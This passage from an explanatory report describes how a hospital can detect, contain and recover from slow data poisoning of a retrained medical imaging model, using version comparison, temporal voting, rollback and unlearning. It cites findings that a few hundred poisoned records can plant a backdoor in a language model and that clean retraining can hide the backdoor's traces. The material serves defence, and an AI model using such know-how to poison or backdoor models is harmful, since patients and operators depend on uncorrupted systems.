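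A simpler precaution is to stop alarms from starting retraining automatically. The hospital could also limit each contributor's share of any new training set and always include older records that people have checked. With a limit of 5%, the attacker could place at most 50 records among the 1,000, unless several contributors worked together.

### Comparing versions of the model

If engineers have a set of questions that reveals a problem, they can find out when it began by running saved versions of the model on those questions. They can start with the middle version, then test earlier versions if it shows the problem or later ones if it doesn't, halving the range each time. With 16 versions, this takes about four tests. The method works if the problem persists once it appears, though the results may be too uncertain to date a small problem exactly.

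Abtahi and colleagues propose a continuous version of this comparison for health care, in a framework called MEDLEY. The current model and the two before it would read each image, and radiologists would review disagreements concentrated in particular groups. Since expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, the hospital would first measure the normal rate of disagreement. A sudden rise in one demographic group, or for one kind of decision, would be suspicious.

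Models from other vendors could help interpret the result. If they agree with the current version but not with the older ones, medical practice has probably changed. If only one vendor's model disagrees with the rest, that model is more suspect.

Nobody has validated the proposal in clinics, and Abtahi and colleagues have not assessed how much computing it needs, how many alerts it produces or how many of them are false alarms. Comparing only the last three versions is a poor way to find slow corruption. By the eighth quarter, the current model has trained on 250 false labels, the previous one on about 219 and the one before that on about 188, so all three may make the same mistake. The hospital should include the original model in the comparison.

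### A vote among models from different periods

The hospital can also limit how many models one bad period affects. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, describe attacks by when they happen instead of how many records they alter. If t_end is the end of data collection, and t_first and t_last are the dates of the first and last records the attacker changed, then

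earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1.

If the latest quarter is quarter 8, an attack that ran through quarters 5 and 6 has an earliness of 4 and a duration of 2. The definitions assume that an attacker cannot backdate records. A hospital could ensure this by dating each record by when its own server first received it.

Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a separate model on each period and takes a majority vote among the latest ones. Suppose the hospital has eight quarterly models, and seven classify an X-ray as pneumonia while the quarter 3 model classifies it as healthy. In the worst case, an attacker would switch the vote of every model trained since the attack began.

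| Attack began in | Pneumonia votes, worst case | Healthy votes, worst case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 8 | 6 | 2 | Pneumonia |
| Quarter 7 | 5 | 3 | Pneumonia |
| Quarter 6 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Quarter 5 | 3 | 5 | Healthy |

The reading is therefore safe against any attack that began in the last two quarters, however many records it altered. In general, an answer is safe against an attack of earliness τ if

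votes for the answer > votes for any rival + τ,

counting only the models from before the attack. The same calculation is useful after an alarm. If all the data may already be corrupt and the models vote seven to one for an answer, an attack of one or two quarters cannot have decided the result.

Training each model on a longer period weakens the protection. If each one used the latest four quarters of data, one bad quarter could affect four models and turn the seven-to-one vote into a three-to-five defeat.

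Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which a classifier had to sort into 41 categories. They report that, for a sizeable share of headlines, a vote among 24 monthly models was provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The baseline, a single model trained on the latest month, was right only 54% of the time.

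Older data helped for some subjects and hurt for others. Extending the training period from one month to twelve raised accuracy from 52% to 62% on travel headlines but lowered it from 59% to 26% on world news. A hospital might see a similar difference between a stable disease and a new one.

The operator still trains only one new model per period, but has to run all the models to get an answer. Wang and Feizi reduced the computation this takes by giving every model the same pretrained network and training only a small final part separately. But if somebody had corrupted the shared network, every vote could be wrong.

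The guarantee does not cover the hospital's two-year attack, because all eight models would train on some false labels. Voting might still help, since each model would train on only about 31 of the 250 false labels, which may be too few to teach it the error.

### Deciding whether to pause retraining

| What the engineers find | What to do about retraining |
|---|---|
| The alarm does not repeat on fresh samples | Continue, but keep the long-term monitors running |
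| A known event explains the change, and independently checked records are correct | Continue, with a separate reference for the new data |
| One source supplied false labels | Leave out that source and recheck its earlier records |
| The model has got worse on a group or topic, and nobody knows why | Pause all retraining and consider going back to an older version |

Late labels make the decision harder. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that poisoned data may enter retraining before anyone detects it, and that the labels operators would normally use to measure the damage may also be corrupt. The hospital could hold every batch for a quarter before training on it, so that later test results have time to expose some false labels, but the model would then be slower to learn about new equipment and diseases.

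### How far to roll back

Rolling back means returning to a saved version, or snapshot, of the model. Even the last version that passed its tests may already be corrupt. If a check has probability p of catching the corruption, the chance that it misses n corrupt versions in a row is (1 − p)^n. The table shows how many versions the hospital would have to go back for this chance to fall below 5%.

| Chance that each check catches the corruption | Versions to go back |
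|---|---|
| 80% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |

These numbers are minimums because they assume that each check is independent and equally likely to detect the corruption. Slow corruption is hardest to detect at the beginning, and a benchmark that misses it once will probably miss it again. Abtahi and colleagues estimated delays of 6 to 12 months for some systems, which is two to four quarterly versions. A hospital would do better to use the delays it measured by planting harmless errors in a copy of its own system. If investigators can date the first false record, they should choose a snapshot from before that date, even if later versions show no symptoms.

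The hospital should therefore keep the original model, every quarterly version for at least the longest plausible delay, and perhaps one version a year from before that. Storage is cheap, since a 13-billion-parameter model takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Each snapshot needs a list of its training records and their sources, the training code and settings, and the test results. The training pipeline should not have permission to overwrite any of them.

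Wang's system for hardware faults also records which snapshots it has verified. It uses the newest snapshot if its numerical checks support doing so, and otherwise returns to the latest verified one. The hospital could likewise treat each new version as provisional until people have checked a sample of its training records and it has passed tests written after its release.

*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes automatic rollback. The system saves the model's weights before each new task and tests for poison after the model has learned it. If it detects any, it restores the old weights and skips the task. In the paper's image experiments, one corrupted task made a continually trained model worse at earlier and later tasks, but the same corrupted data did not harm the other classes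 when the model learned everything together.

The test measures how much a task changes the model's internal activations and compares this with the change from an early task that is assumed to be clean. It was studied mainly on attacks that corrupt much of one task. A few false labels in every batch would probably change the activations much less.

### Repairing the model

Rolling back also removes what the model has learned from clean data since the restored version was saved. If that version was not trained on images from the new scanner, radiologists may have to read those images without it until engineers train a replacement.

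Training the corrupt model further on clean data can leave the corruption in place. When Souly and colleagues continued to train a backdoored language model on clean text, the backdoor weakened only slowly, while the model's mistakes on phrases similar to the trigger disappeared much faster. Further training could therefore remove some of the clues that help testers find the backdoor.

Retraining without the false records works only if investigators find enough of them. If an attacker planted 1,000 poisoned documents and investigators found 700, the remaining 300 would still exceed the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of bad data without complete retraining. *Potion* (2024) reports that two leading methods failed unless investigators had identified at least 80% of the poison, and even then had only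 limited success. Another method removed much of the poison's effect but badly damaged the model's general performance.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) treats retraining from scratch without the detected poison as the upper limit on recovery, though this takes much more computation. It also tests an alternative that needs less computation, which divides the data into ten parts, trains a model on each and retrains only the models whose data contained poison. This would save the hospital a lot of work if each part held the records of a few hospitals, because one bad source would then affect only one model. If the hospital had divided the records at random, the 250 false labels would almost certainly have reached all ten parts.

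The hospital also has to recheck labels that the corrupt model influenced. Suppose the model missed 500 pneumonias, and radiologists accepted one in five of those readings. Deleting the attacker's records would leave 100 false labels in the archive, because the attacker didn't write them. Radiologists should first recheck the "healthy" diagnoses in the affected group where the current and restored models disagree. Engineers can then retrain the restored model on the corrected records and test it on the full benchmark and the new questions that revealed the problem.
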